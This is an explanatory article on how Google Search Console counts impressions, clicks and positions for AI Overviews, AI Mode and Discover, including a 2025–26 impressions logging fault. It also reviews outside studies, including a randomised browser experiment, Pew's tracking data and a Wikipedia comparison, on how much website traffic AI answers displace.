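# Click data for generative AI features in Google Search Console

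## Background: AI answers in Google Search and the tool that counts visits

Google Search Console is a free tool that shows website owners how their pages perform in Google Search. After proving to Google that they own a site, they can look up how often Google showed links to it, how often people clicked those links, which pages they clicked on, and which countries and kinds of device the clicks came from. They can see these figures only for their own sites. Since 2024 Google has added AI-written answers to many of its results pages, and site owners have wanted to know how many people still click through to their sites after reading one. Search Console did not count these clicks separately until December 2026.

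People with different levels of expertise use Search Console. Google's *The new Search Console Insights report is here* (2025) describes a simplified view for content creators, bloggers and site owners who are not data experts. Large publishers and shops employ specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making pages easier to find, who may have Search Console open all day.

Many website owners depend on clicks for income. A page with advertisements earns money when somebody loads it. A newspaper sells most of its online subscriptions to people who are already on its site, and a web shop needs visitors to sell anything. Google's guide to AI search for website owners also suggests that people who come from AI features may go on to subscribe or buy something. Somebody who only reads the gist of an article on Google's page doesn't subscribe or buy anything, even if the summary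 links to the newspaper that paid for the reporting. Clicks matter less to some sites. For example, a government department that wants people to know how to renew a passport may not mind much where they read the instructions.

### Where the AI answers appear, and where the links are

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary with links, shown on the ordinary Google results page. It first appeared in the United States in May 2024. By June 2026 it had over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Google adds an AI Overview automatically when its systems judge that a summary would usefully add to the ordinary results. Google's *AI features and your website* notes that this often isn't the case. People can't switch the feature off, but after searching they can choose a "Web" filter that leaves only text links, as Google's *Find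 information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains.

*5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) describes where links appear in AI answers, as Google was changing the layout in May 2026. Some links are right beside the words they support. In an answer about cycling down the California coast, for example, the bullet point on terrain might link to a touring guide, and the one on daily mileage to a blog post about training. Other links come at the end, as suggestions for further reading. Google also labels links to news sites that the user subscribes to. On a desktop computer, hovering over a link shows a small preview with the site's name or the page's title. Budaraju, a vice president at Google, says the preview helps because people may hesitate to click when they aren't sure where a link goes.

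A "Show more" button may hide part of a summary, including any links in that part, until the user clicks it. The ordinary results still appear on the page, so a site can have one link in the summary and another further down.

AI Mode is Google's conversational search. A user can open it directly or, on a phone, enter it by typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview. It then works much like a chatbot, and questions can be text, speech or a picture. The AI-written answer is the main thing on the page, and Google shows a plain set of web links instead only when it has too little confidence in what the AI would write. When AI Mode opened to the US public in 2025, the links were to the right of the answer, according to The Nightly's *Google launches AI mode for search*. AI Mode also has the links beside the text and the reading suggestions at the end that Budaraju describes.

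Google put AI Mode's audience at more than one billion monthly users in June 2026. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A monthly user is normally anyone who used a feature at least once in the month. AI Overviews appear without being requested, so their total presumably includes people who scrolled straight past one. Neither audience figure gives the share of searches that end in an AI answer, or the share of AI answers that lead to a website visit.

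The third place is Discover, a personalised feed of articles on phones. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing, describes it as a feed on Android and in the Google app. Google picks the articles from what it knows of users' interests, without a search query, and shows each one as a card with a title, a few lines of text and an image. Tapping the card opens the article. Google has added AI features to Discover, including one it calls AI Overviews in Discover. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)* briefly describes the layout, in which a link to a site may be a standard card or part of a carousel, a row of cards that the user swipes sideways. Google credits the appearance to the page that supplied the information. A summary in Search answers a question the user asked, whereas one in Discover gives away part of a story the user might otherwise have tapped on.

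AI Overviews and AI Mode can both use a technique Google calls query fan-out. The AI model turns one question into several related searches and runs them at the same time, and Google's systems then write a single answer from the pages they find. Google's example is the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", for which the model might search "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

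As a result, a gardening site can appear in an answer because of a search that no person typed. It may also appear next to sites that would never have shared a results page with it, since a question about weeds can bring up a chemicals retailer, an organic gardening blog and a university's advice page together.

### Impressions, clicks and click-through rate

Search Console describes a site's performance mainly with three numbers. A fourth, average position, measures how far up the page a link appeared. It is of limited use for AI Overviews because Google gives every link in an overview the same position. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* provides the definitions.

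An impression is one display of a link to the site. In ordinary results, Google counts an impression as soon as the link is on the results page the user has open, even if they never scroll down to it. In an AI Overview, Google counts one only if the user scrolls or expands the summary until the link comes into view. Discover cards also have to come into view. An impression in an AI Overview is therefore somewhat better evidence that a person saw the link than an impression at the bottom of an ordinary results page, though in both cases nobody knows whether they read it. If the AI-written text draws on a site's work without linking to it, nothing appears in Search Console.

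A click is one visit to the site from a link on Google. Pressing "Show more" or asking a follow-up question doesn't count, because the user is still on Google. If a user opens a link, goes back and opens the same link again, that counts as one click, but opening a different link counts as a second click.

The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions. A site that gets 30 clicks on 1,000 impressions has a CTR of 3%.

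It's hard to tell from CTR alone, without the click and impression counts, whether a publisher is better or worse off. Suppose that in the following month Google shows the same site's links twice as often, and the site gets 40 clicks on 2,000 impressions. Its CTR has dropped to 2%, but ten more people have visited. CTR can also rise while a site's audience shrinks, if the site loses most of its impressions but keeps its most loyal readers.

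Comparing CTRs between different parts of Google is harder still, because impressions aren't counted in quite the same way. In AI Mode, Google treats every follow-up question as a new query. If a person asks four questions in a row, sees a link to the same travel site under each answer, and clicks only the last one, the site gets four impressions and one click, a CTR of 25%. If the person had put everything into one long question and then clicked, the same visit would have produced a CTR of 100%.

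Search and Discover also count impressions differently. When two links to one site appear together in an AI answer in Search, they count as one impression in the site's total, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. If two AI results from one site appear in the same Discover list, Google counts both, which lowers the Discover rate a little, all else equal. How much these differences matter probably varies a good deal from site to site.

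### The visits that nobody records

When an AI answer appears, how many people still visit the sites it draws on, and who can measure that?

In the weedy lawn example, someone types the question, reads in the AI Overview that they should pull the weeds before they seed, and leaves without clicking. Each site whose link came into view gets one impression and no click. If Google had shown only the ordinary list, this person might well have clicked on one of those sites, but they might also have found the answer in the two lines of text under a search result, or given up. A displaced click is a visit that a site would have received if Google had shown no AI answer. No log of clicks can contain it because it never took place. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) tells the publishers who read his newsletter that even the newest Search Console reports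 can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

Estimating displaced clicks requires comparing similar searches with and without an AI answer. Google is by far in the best position to do this because it controls when AI answers appear and sees what people do next on both kinds of page, across every site. A site owner sees only their own site, and outside researchers have to work from samples of websites or of people who agree to have their searches observed. Google has published few of its own numbers. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reviewed the company's blog posts and its executives' statements and found no click figures for AI features from before 17 July 2026.

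AI features may also bring websites some additional visits. Query fan-out may bring up pages that rank too low in the ordinary results for anyone to find, and some of those pages will get visits they would never have had. Google advises people to follow the links and check anything important, since AI answers can be wrong, and some people presumably do. Kanchwala reports Pichai's statement that AI features are behind the fastest growth in Google searches in five years. If people search more, total visits can hold up even if each search leads to fewer of them.

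In a hypothetical example, 100 searches used to produce 50 visits to websites, and people now make 125 searches, of which 40% lead to a visit. Websites still get 50 visits in total, but a particular publisher could lose visits if those 50 now went to different sites. A site owner with only their own figures can't tell whether Google is sending fewer visits overall or dividing them differently among sites.

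Since 1 December 2026, site owners have had a count of the clicks that AI features send them. Barry Schwartz, founder of the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, first reported the change on 29 November in *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative Al Features Report* (2026). He relied on one anonymous source and included a mock-up screenshot that he had made and labelled as such. Google announced the change two days later in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026) on its main blog and *Deeper insights into your Search generative AI and property group performance* (2026) on its blog for site owners. Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026) that clicks and CTR began to reach sites worldwide that day, alongside the existing impressions. The announcement came two days before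 a legal deadline in the United Kingdom, where the competition regulator had ordered Google in June to give publishers figures of this kind.

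## 2023 to early 2026: AI clicks are counted but not shown separately

Google first offered AI-written answers in Search in May 2023, in an experiment called Search Generative Experience. People in the United States could join a waiting list to try it. Liz Reid of Google told Search Engine Roundtable that it was only an experiment and that Google had no plans at that point to include it in Search Console. John Mueller, a Google search analyst, said that as far as he knew the visits would carry the normal Google referrer, the address a browser sends to show a site where a visitor came from. Since visits from AI answers and ordinary results had the same referrer, site owners couldn't tell them apart in their own visitor statistics either.

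Google still wasn't counting the experiment's links in August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Performance Reporting Not Tracking Search Generative Experience Yet* (2023). The omission probably mattered little while only volunteers saw the answers.

Schwartz doubted from the start that Google would ever show these clicks separately, because it had refused to do so for featured snippets. A featured snippet is an extract from a single web page, with a link, that Google usually puts at the top of the results. In 2016 Google gave some testers a Search Console filter for featured snippets, but it never released it.

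### AI Overviews and AI Mode join the combined total

When AI Overviews launched to the US public in May 2024, Google began counting impressions and clicks for their links. In an interview for Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* (2024), Budaraju said Google would combine these with the impressions and clicks from ordinary results, and site owners would not be able to view either set separately.

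Budaraju also said that links in AI Overviews had a higher CTR than ordinary results. Google must have had separate click data to compare the two rates, but site owners couldn't make the same comparison for their own sites. Schwartz, who wrote the article, suspected that Google was hiding poor click figures. That's possible, but Google may just have been following existing practice. According to the same article, it already didn't show clicks on featured snippets separately, and Microsoft did the same with AI answers in Bing.

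Search Console's Performance report shows the combined total under the "Web" search type. The report's filters can't separate AI Overviews from ordinary results, because even the total for a single query or page includes both.

Glenn Gabe, an SEO consultant, tried to get around this, as described in Search Engine Roundtable's *The Maddening Adventure Of Tracking AI Overviews In Google Search Console* (2024). He looked for queries where a site was fairly low on the first page of ordinary results but also had a link in the AI Overview at the top. The site's average position should have jumped once AI Overviews launched. For one query, the site ranked seventh in the ordinary results according to a tracking tool, and its average position in Search Console was about nine. After the launch, the average improved only a little, and clicks and CTR hardly changed. For a second query, where the site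 ranked fifth, the average position got worse.

Gabe may have found so little because links in AI Overviews were seen too rarely to change a page's average position much. At the time, AI Overviews appeared only to logged-in users in the United States, and Google kept changing when it showed them and which sites it linked to. Suppose a page is ninth in the ordinary results, and its link in an AI Overview, at position 1, comes into view in one search out of twenty. The average position is then (19 × 9 + 1) ÷ 20, or 8.6, which is too close to 9 to distinguish from normal variation.

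Repeating the searches by hand doesn't help much either. The links beside an AI Overview change as a user clicks on different parts of it, and the same search may bring up different sites a minute later, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) pointed out.

Google added AI Mode clicks to the same total in June 2025. Some site owners noticed the new data a few days before Google confirmed the change, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025) reported on 17 June. Google also removed a note that AI Mode reporting wasn't live yet from its guide for site owners. A site's reported clicks could therefore go up that month simply because Google had started counting visits it had previously left out. Gabe argued in GSQI's *How Google’s AI Mode Is Tracked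 In Google Search Console* (2025) that AI Mode should have had its own search type, as images, videos and news do.

### The filter that didn't exist

On 15 September 2025, Google briefly appeared to have given site owners the data they wanted on AI features. Adrian Coutin posted in Google's help forum that Google had added this data to the Performance report. Coutin is a "Platinum Product Expert", a senior member of the forum who doesn't necessarily speak for Google. A screenshot showed a filter with the option "AI overview". The SEO consultant Gagan Ghotra shared the news with the words "FINALLY HAPPENING", according to PPC Land (2025).

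Mueller replied the same day that there was no such filter and that the screenshot was fake. Coutin deleted the post and apologised, saying it had initially had approval, though it isn't clear whose. Ghotra asked him whether Google's product managers had told him to write it and got no answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *No, Google Search Console Did Not Add An AI Overviews Filter* (2025).

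In January 2026 another site owner asked Mueller whether Google planned to add separate AI data. He answered that few decisions are permanent but that he had nothing to announce (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Console Adding AI Visibility Reporting?*, 2026). Google began showing AI impressions separately that June (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026) and AI clicks in December (Southern, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, 2026).

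### How Google counts positions and duplicate links

Links in an AI Overview share a position because Google treats the summary as one block on the results page. If the block comes first, they all get position 1. Google's help page gives this rule, and Mueller described it in May 2025 in Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies*, adding that he didn't know whether an AI Overview always came first. PPC Land (2026) cites research by Ahrefs, an SEO software company, on 10 million results pages, in which 8.64% of AI Overviews appeared below first place, some of them in sixth.

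When a site has several links on one results page, Google records only the highest position. A site that is eighth in the ordinary results and also has a link in an AI Overview at the top gets position 1 for that search. However, Google records a position only for links that get an impression. If the AI Overview link is hidden and the user doesn't click "Show more" to reveal it, the site should get position 8 instead.

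In AI Mode, a link's position depends on where it appears in the answer. When Google added AI Mode to the total, it explained on its help page that positions are calculated the same way as on an ordinary results page. Each link can have its own position, but links in a carousel or a block of images share one. A later version of the page omits this explanation and keeps only the rule that a follow-up question counts as a new query.

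Even with the original wording, Gabe couldn't work out the numbering in every case. On desktop, he expected the panel of links to the right of an answer to take position 1 if the answer itself had no ordinary links, and a position after those links if it did. On a phone, the same links are in a carousel and share a position. Small link icons in the text open another list of links, and his tests of how Google numbers those links were inconclusive. After a follow-up question, the numbering restarts from 1, and Search Console doesn't show that the query was a follow-up.

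An average position of 4 could therefore come from a page that is always fourth in the ordinary results, or from one that is seventh there but sometimes appears in an AI Overview at the top.

The third rule, which Mueller stated in January 2026, is that Google counts one impression when a page appears both in an AI Overview and as an ordinary result. PPC Land traces the answer to a question from Jamie Indigo, which Mark Williams-Cook, a director at the SEO agency Candour, then shared on LinkedIn. Williams-Cook had expected two impressions, because Google used to count some special features, such as boxes of tweets, separately.

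Google's help page doesn't cover this exact case. Its closest example is a knowledge panel, a box of facts and links about one subject. If a panel has both a text link and an image link to the same page, the page gets one impression. Mueller's answer applies the same approach to links in different parts of the results page, which is consistent with the written rules but not strictly implied by them.

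Because of this rule, an AI Overview doesn't add an impression for a page that was already on the results page. It can add one for a page that the user wouldn't otherwise have reached because it was on the second or third page of results. A site with many such pages could see its impressions rise sharply when AI Overviews start to link to them.

### Why the total can't be split

Suppose that a site has 10,000 impressions and 400 clicks in one month, a CTR of 4%. The next month it has 20,000 impressions and again 400 clicks, so its CTR halves to 2%. The owner would like to know whether the AI features brought any of those visits. Here are two possible answers, assuming that there were no AI clicks in the first month:

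| | Ordinary clicks | AI clicks | Total clicks | Total impressions | CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Month one | 400 | 0 | 400 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Month two, version A | 300 | 100 | 400 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Month two, version B | 400 | 0 | 400 | 20,000 | 2% |

The owner could see only the last three columns, which are identical in versions A and B. In version A, ordinary results brought 100 fewer visits than the month before, and the AI features made up the difference. In version B, ordinary results brought as many visits as the month before, and the AI features brought none. An owner who knew that version A was true might work on getting more links in AI answers, but in version B that would look like a waste of time.

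Any number of AI clicks from 0 to 400 fits the same total. Looking at one page at a time narrows the range but doesn't reveal the split. If a page had 40 clicks, anywhere from none to all of them could have come from AI features. The source of the extra 10,000 impressions is equally unclear, since they might come from AI answers or from ordinary results for searches in which the site hadn't appeared before.

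Many site owners had charts somewhat like this one, often with falling clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Great Decoupling Of Google Search* (2025) describes screenshots in which impressions held steady or rose while clicks fell. People in the search industry called the shape an alligator because the two lines opened like jaws, and they mostly blamed AI Overviews. Outside studies found lower click-through rates where AI Overviews appeared, but a site's own chart couldn't show the cause. It also turned out that Google had been counting too many impressions.

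### The impressions fault of 2025 and 2026

On 3 April 2026 Google announced that it had been recording impressions wrongly since 13 May 2025. A spokesperson said the error had made the numbers too high. PPC Land (2026) reports that Brodie Clark, an independent SEO consultant, had noticed in late March that impressions for online shops' product listings were rising sharply on desktop computers, even though Google normally counts an impression there only after a user selects a product. Someone who replied to Clark had seen these impressions rise by 300–400% from about 25 March, with no matching rise in clicks. CTR on the affected sites fell from about 4% to under 1%, which is roughly what a four- or fivefold rise in impressions would cause if clicks stayed the same.

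Google didn't explain what had gone wrong, so it's unclear whether the jumps in March and the error dating from May 2025 were the same problem.

In its first notice, Google said that clicks and all other figures were unaffected. In Search Engine Roundtable's *GSC Logging Error Yielded Inflated Impressions Since May 2025* (2026), Gabe asked how that could be true of CTR, which Google calculates from impressions. Google's later notice in *Data anomalies in Search Console* lists CTR and average position among the affected figures and gives 27 April 2026 as the end of the fault. Google still maintains that clicks were correct, although Clark had also seen some that made little sense, such as clicks on product listings from people who had supposedly searched for just "product".

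*Google fixes Search Console's year-long data logging issue* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Mueller's confirmation that Google would correct only new data and leave the old figures as they were. About 50 weeks of impressions are therefore unreliable, and site owners can't correct them because Google hasn't published the size of the error. The error may have varied a lot between sites. *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that Gabe checked several accounts after the fix and saw no change in impressions.

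Suppose a site actually gets 10,000 impressions and 400 clicks every month, and the error adds 2,500 impressions. Its reported CTR is 4% in April 2025, 3.2% in June 2025 and 4% again in May 2026. On a chart, users' interest appears to fall and then recover, though their behaviour has not changed. Comparing two months within the faulty period is reliable only if the error was equally large in both, which nobody outside Google can check.

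The fault may have made the gap in the alligator charts look wider from May 2025 onwards, but it doesn't fully explain the charts. AI Overviews had been running for a year before the fault began, so any gap that opened in that year has another cause. The fault also can't account for falling clicks, if Google is right that it didn't affect them.

Another change affected impressions in the middle of the faulty period. Until September 2025, anyone could ask Google to show 100 results on one page, and programs that track sites' rankings used this option heavily. An ordinary result gets an impression as soon as it's on the open page, so a site in 90th place could get one when only a program had loaded the list. When Google removed the option, 87.7% of the sites in an analysis by Tyler Gargula lost impressions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact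 With Google Blocking Bots*. Many in the industry suspected that the lost impressions had come from these programs. If so, the programs, rather than AI answers or people, caused part of the earlier growth in impressions.

Clicks are the safer figure for comparisons across these years, but what they count changed too. Clicks for July 2024 include visits from AI Overviews and ordinary results, while those for July 2025 also include visits from AI Mode. A site with the same total in both months may have lost ordinary visits and gained AI Mode ones, but its owner can't tell from the Performance report.

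## 2025 and 2026: outside studies and Google's own claims about traffic

Researchers outside Google couldn't separate AI clicks from other clicks in Search Console either, so they estimated the effect of AI features on traffic in other ways. Some tracked volunteers' browsing, while others pooled Search Console figures from many sites or followed visits to one very large site. Their estimates range from a drop of about 5% in visits to Wikipedia to a 61% drop in click-through rate on a set of informational searches. Google maintained that it was sending websites about as many clicks as before.

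Most of these studies are observational, meaning the researchers recorded what happened without changing anything. They compared searches that showed an AI Overview with searches that didn't, or one year with another. Such comparisons can mislead. Someone looking up the number of ounces in a pound might not click on anything even without an AI Overview, because a line of text under the first result is enough. If Google often shows AI Overviews for searches like this one, searches with AI Overviews will have a low CTR even if the overviews have no effect on clicks.

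A randomised experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who sees AI Overviews. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in what they search for and how readily they click. If the group that sees AI Overviews clicks less, the AI Overviews are probably the cause.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

In early 2026, the business researchers Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment of this kind, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They built an extension for desktop Chrome that recorded each participant's searches and clicks for two weeks. For some participants, the extension also removed the AI Overview from every results page and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap.

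The participants were Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and the extension checked that they had been reasonably active online in the previous 20 days. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study, according to PPC Land, which reviewed a revised version of the paper from June. The researchers excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google, since their searches were unlikely to resemble other people's.

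The study randomly assigned 396 participants to a control group that saw Google as usual, 374 to a group that saw no AI Overviews, and 295 to a group that the extension sent to AI Mode for every search. In the first two groups, over 95% said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any change or weren't sure, so few of them can have changed their behaviour to suit the experiment.

About 41% of searches triggered an AI Overview. The extension could detect the AI Overview even when hiding it, which let the researchers compare the same kinds of searches in both groups. On these searches, people who saw the AI Overview made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't. On the remaining searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if they were alike to begin with.

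In the April draft of the paper, AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a seminar summary of the revised paper, gives a reduction of 39.8%. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* reported the first figure as a 38% rise in clicks when the researchers removed AI Overviews, but clicks per search in the April draft rose by about 60%, from 0.38 to 0.61.

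These counts include clicks on links inside the AI Overview but leave out advertisements. The loss of about 25 clicks per 100 searches is therefore a net figure. AI Overviews displaced more ordinary clicks than that, and their own links made up for only a few of them. In an article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen wrote that links in AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

Most searches in the experiment didn't bring up an AI Overview, so the results don't mean that a publisher will lose 40% of its visits from Google. Across all searches, the control group averaged 0.52 clicks per search and the group without AI Overviews averaged 0.64, a difference of 19%. The loss for a particular site depends on what its visitors search for. In the revised paper, the effect was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. For searches aimed at reaching a particular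 site or buying something, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, though they had far fewer of those searches.

The effect also came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, which is where Google puts most of them. Hiding one there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and the first ordinary result gained the most. Hiding one further down made no difference. But Google chose the position of each AI Overview, so the searches where it appeared lower down may be of a different kind. Agarwal and Sen point out that only an experiment that varied the position could show whether moving the summaries down the page would give websites their visits back.

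After two weeks, participants in both groups were equally satisfied with Google and rated the quality of the information and the ease of finding it about the same. These ratings are weaker evidence than the click counts, because a five-point scale might not pick up a few seconds saved on each search, and most people hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

The AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Its members were also much less satisfied. But many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed may not be typical. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory. People who choose AI Mode for a difficult question may also behave differently from people who have to use it to find their bank's website.

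The experiment ran for two weeks on desktop computers in one country, so it doesn't cover phones, where a summary takes up more of the screen and the links may be hidden behind a button. It ended in February 2026, three months before Google announced the new link layout that Budaraju described. If more people click on links next to the text, the net loss might now be smaller.

### Which searches bring up an AI Overview

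The best-known observational study is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, from July 2025. Pew, an American research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults, with their consent. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link in the AI Overview itself in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

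Pew also found that only 8% of searches of one or two words produced an AI Overview, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more and 60% of those that started with a question word such as "who" or "why". Many short searches are the name of a site that somebody wants to visit, and those people will click its link regardless of what else is on the page. Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates could therefore have existed without AI Overviews.

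In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later used a statistical model to account for the length of a search, whether it started with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how often each person clicked in general. For short searches that weren't questions, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an AI Overview as without one. The difference was somewhat smaller for longer searches.

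Chapekis and colleagues nevertheless say they can't show cause and effect, and with good reason. The model treats "cheap flights to Lima" and "capital city of Peru" as the same kind of search, because both have four words, no question word and no verb. But someone looking for flights almost has to visit a website, while someone who wants to know the capital needs only one word.

Pew also didn't record which results its participants saw. It ran their searches again in April and checked whether an AI Overview appeared then. Some searches must have ended up in the wrong group, which would tend to make the gap in click rates between the two groups look smaller than it was if the mistakes were random. Pew probably missed some clicks too, because it counted a click only if the link was still on the results page weeks later. This may be one reason Pew's click rates are so much lower than those in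 the experiment, even for searches without AI Overviews. The gap between Pew's two groups is more informative than either percentage alone.

Google told reporters that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The searches of nine hundred Americans don't represent Google searches worldwide. But the later experiment, which doesn't depend on comparing different searches, found an effect in the same direction.

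### Comparisons over time

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, published the 61% figure in November 2025. Seer used Search Console data from 42 of its clients on 3,119 informational queries, with 25.1 million impressions in ordinary results. The figure is the fall in CTR between June 2024 and September 2025 for queries that had an AI Overview at the end of that period. It doesn't mean that CTR is 61% lower when an AI Overview appears.

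CTR also fell by 41% on queries without an AI Overview, from 2.74% to 1.62%. Something besides AI Overviews was apparently lowering CTR, and Seer suspects that people were taking questions to chatbots and social media. Queries with AI Overviews had a lower CTR than those without in every month of the study. Seer took this as a sign that Google was adding AI Overviews to searches that already got few clicks.

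A rough calculation can allow for the general decline. The study gives the starting CTR for queries with AI Overviews as 1.76%, but this is probably a mistake for 1.56%, which fits both the 61% fall and the gap that Seer reports between the two groups. If that CTR had fallen by 41%, like the other group's, it would have ended at about 0.92%. It ended at 0.61%, about a third lower. This is fairly close to the result of the experiment, but the agreement may be partly luck, because AI Overviews had already launched when the study began and nobody knows whether the two groups would otherwise have declined at the same rate.

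The impressions fault, which began in May 2025, probably made the CTRs at the end of Seer's study too low. It may also affect Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), which put the loss of CTR for top-ranking pages at 58%. Ahrefs compared Search Console data on 300,000 keywords from December 2023, before AI Overviews, with data from a later December, probably in 2025, which would fall within the faulty period.

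Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which covers 5.47 million queries from 53 brands, reports that CTR on queries with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. Seer's own model had predicted a further fall. CTR on informational queries without AI Overviews rose during 2025, whereas Seer's earlier study, which used a different set of queries, showed it falling sharply after February of that year. Seer suggests that it rose because AI Overviews had come to appear on the searches that get few clicks, which left searches with more clicks in the group without them. But Seer gave each query a single label, based on its latest check, and applied it to every month, so queries can't have moved between the groups during the year.

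The update also shows how CTR can mislead. In September 2025, queries where an AI Overview linked to the client's site had 15.8 million impressions and about 399,000 clicks. In October they had 33.1 million impressions and about 400,000 clicks. CTR halved, from 2.52% to 1.21%, though the sites hadn't lost any visits. In November, clicks fell to about 302,000.

Another widely repeated figure, from the traffic-estimation company Similarweb, is that the share of news searches without a click rose from 56% to 69% between May 2024 and May 2025. It covers only news searches, although Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb* (2025) presented it as a figure for searches in general. Accounts also differ on what counts as a search without a click. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it is one where the person didn't click on any link, while Library Learning Space (2025) describes it as one that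 ended without a click to a news site. Under the second definition, someone who went to a government website would count as not clicking.

The increase of 13 percentage points also doesn't measure the effect of AI Overviews, because it covers news searches with and without them and people's interest in the news changes from year to year. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, obtained Similarweb data on the 100 search terms that brought the most traffic to the Mail Online, a British news site. In May 2025, 32 of the terms triggered AI Overviews. For those, 68.8% of searches led to no visit to the site, compared with 54.9% for all 100 terms. As in Pew's study, the terms with AI Overviews may be ones for which people are less inclined to click on a result anyway.

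A study of Wikipedia has a better way of separating AI Overviews from everything else that changed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but weren't yet standard in Germany or France at the end of that year. They compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and did the same for French. These are the average monthly visits per article for English and German:

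| | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The English articles lost almost 16% of their visits, but the German articles lost nearly 11% without AI Overviews, which suggests that AI Overviews caused only part of the English loss. If the English articles had lost the same share as the German ones, they would have had about 3,764 visits a month. They had 5.45% fewer, which is the researchers' estimate of the effect of AI Overviews. The comparison with French gives 4.82%. For English Wikipedia as a whole, the researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

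The method assumes that English and German traffic would have changed at the same rate without AI Overviews. That would be wrong if, for example, Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans did in those months. English and German traffic had moved closely together before May 2024, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out a later difference of this kind.

The 5% effect and the experiment's 40% measure different things. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by around 14%. That average includes searches without an AI Overview, so the comparable figure from the experiment is the 19% across all searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that Wikipedia may lose less than other sites, and that the experiment's volunteers may have been unusually active internet users.

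Some sites may even gain. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that the discussion site Reddit had more comments and more commenters after AI Overviews arrived. Comments don't measure visits directly, but these increases suggest that AI Overviews weren't keeping people away. Reddit is among the sites that AI Overviews link to most often.

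Several of these figures come from companies that sell services to site owners and benefit from the publicity an alarming number brings. Seer advises clients on search, and its November study recommends paying for tools that track AI answers, including its own. Ahrefs sells marketing software, and Similarweb sells traffic data. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and Seer openly corrected its earlier claim that queries without AI Overviews were gaining clicks. But the experiment and the Pew and Wikipedia studies deserve more weight, because their researchers have no such products or services to sell.

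### What Google said about clicks

Google also has a commercial interest in the answer, and it published much less. At a marketing event in May 2025, its executives called clicks from AI search "more highly qualified". When someone asked for evidence, a representative said Google had "no data to share", according to Search Engine Journal.

Google's fullest statement came on 6 August 2025, two weeks after Pew's report. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from ordinary results to websites had been "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly return to Google. In her account, people with a quick question may stop at the AI answer, but those who want to explore a subject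 or buy something still click. She dismissed outside reports of dramatic declines as based on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before the AI features.

The post gives no click numbers beyond "billions" a day. It doesn't specify how much change still counts as stable, how quickly a user has to return to the search results before a click stops counting as high quality, or which countries the figures cover. AI Overviews had been standard in the United States since May 2024, so a comparison of summer 2024 with summer 2025 includes them in both years. Any visits that American searches lost when the feature launched would already be missing from the 2024 figure.

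In a later Bloomberg interview, Reid called the less valuable visits "bounce" clicks, where somebody opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves. She said that AI mostly reduces these clicks, according to Search Engine Land's summary, *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

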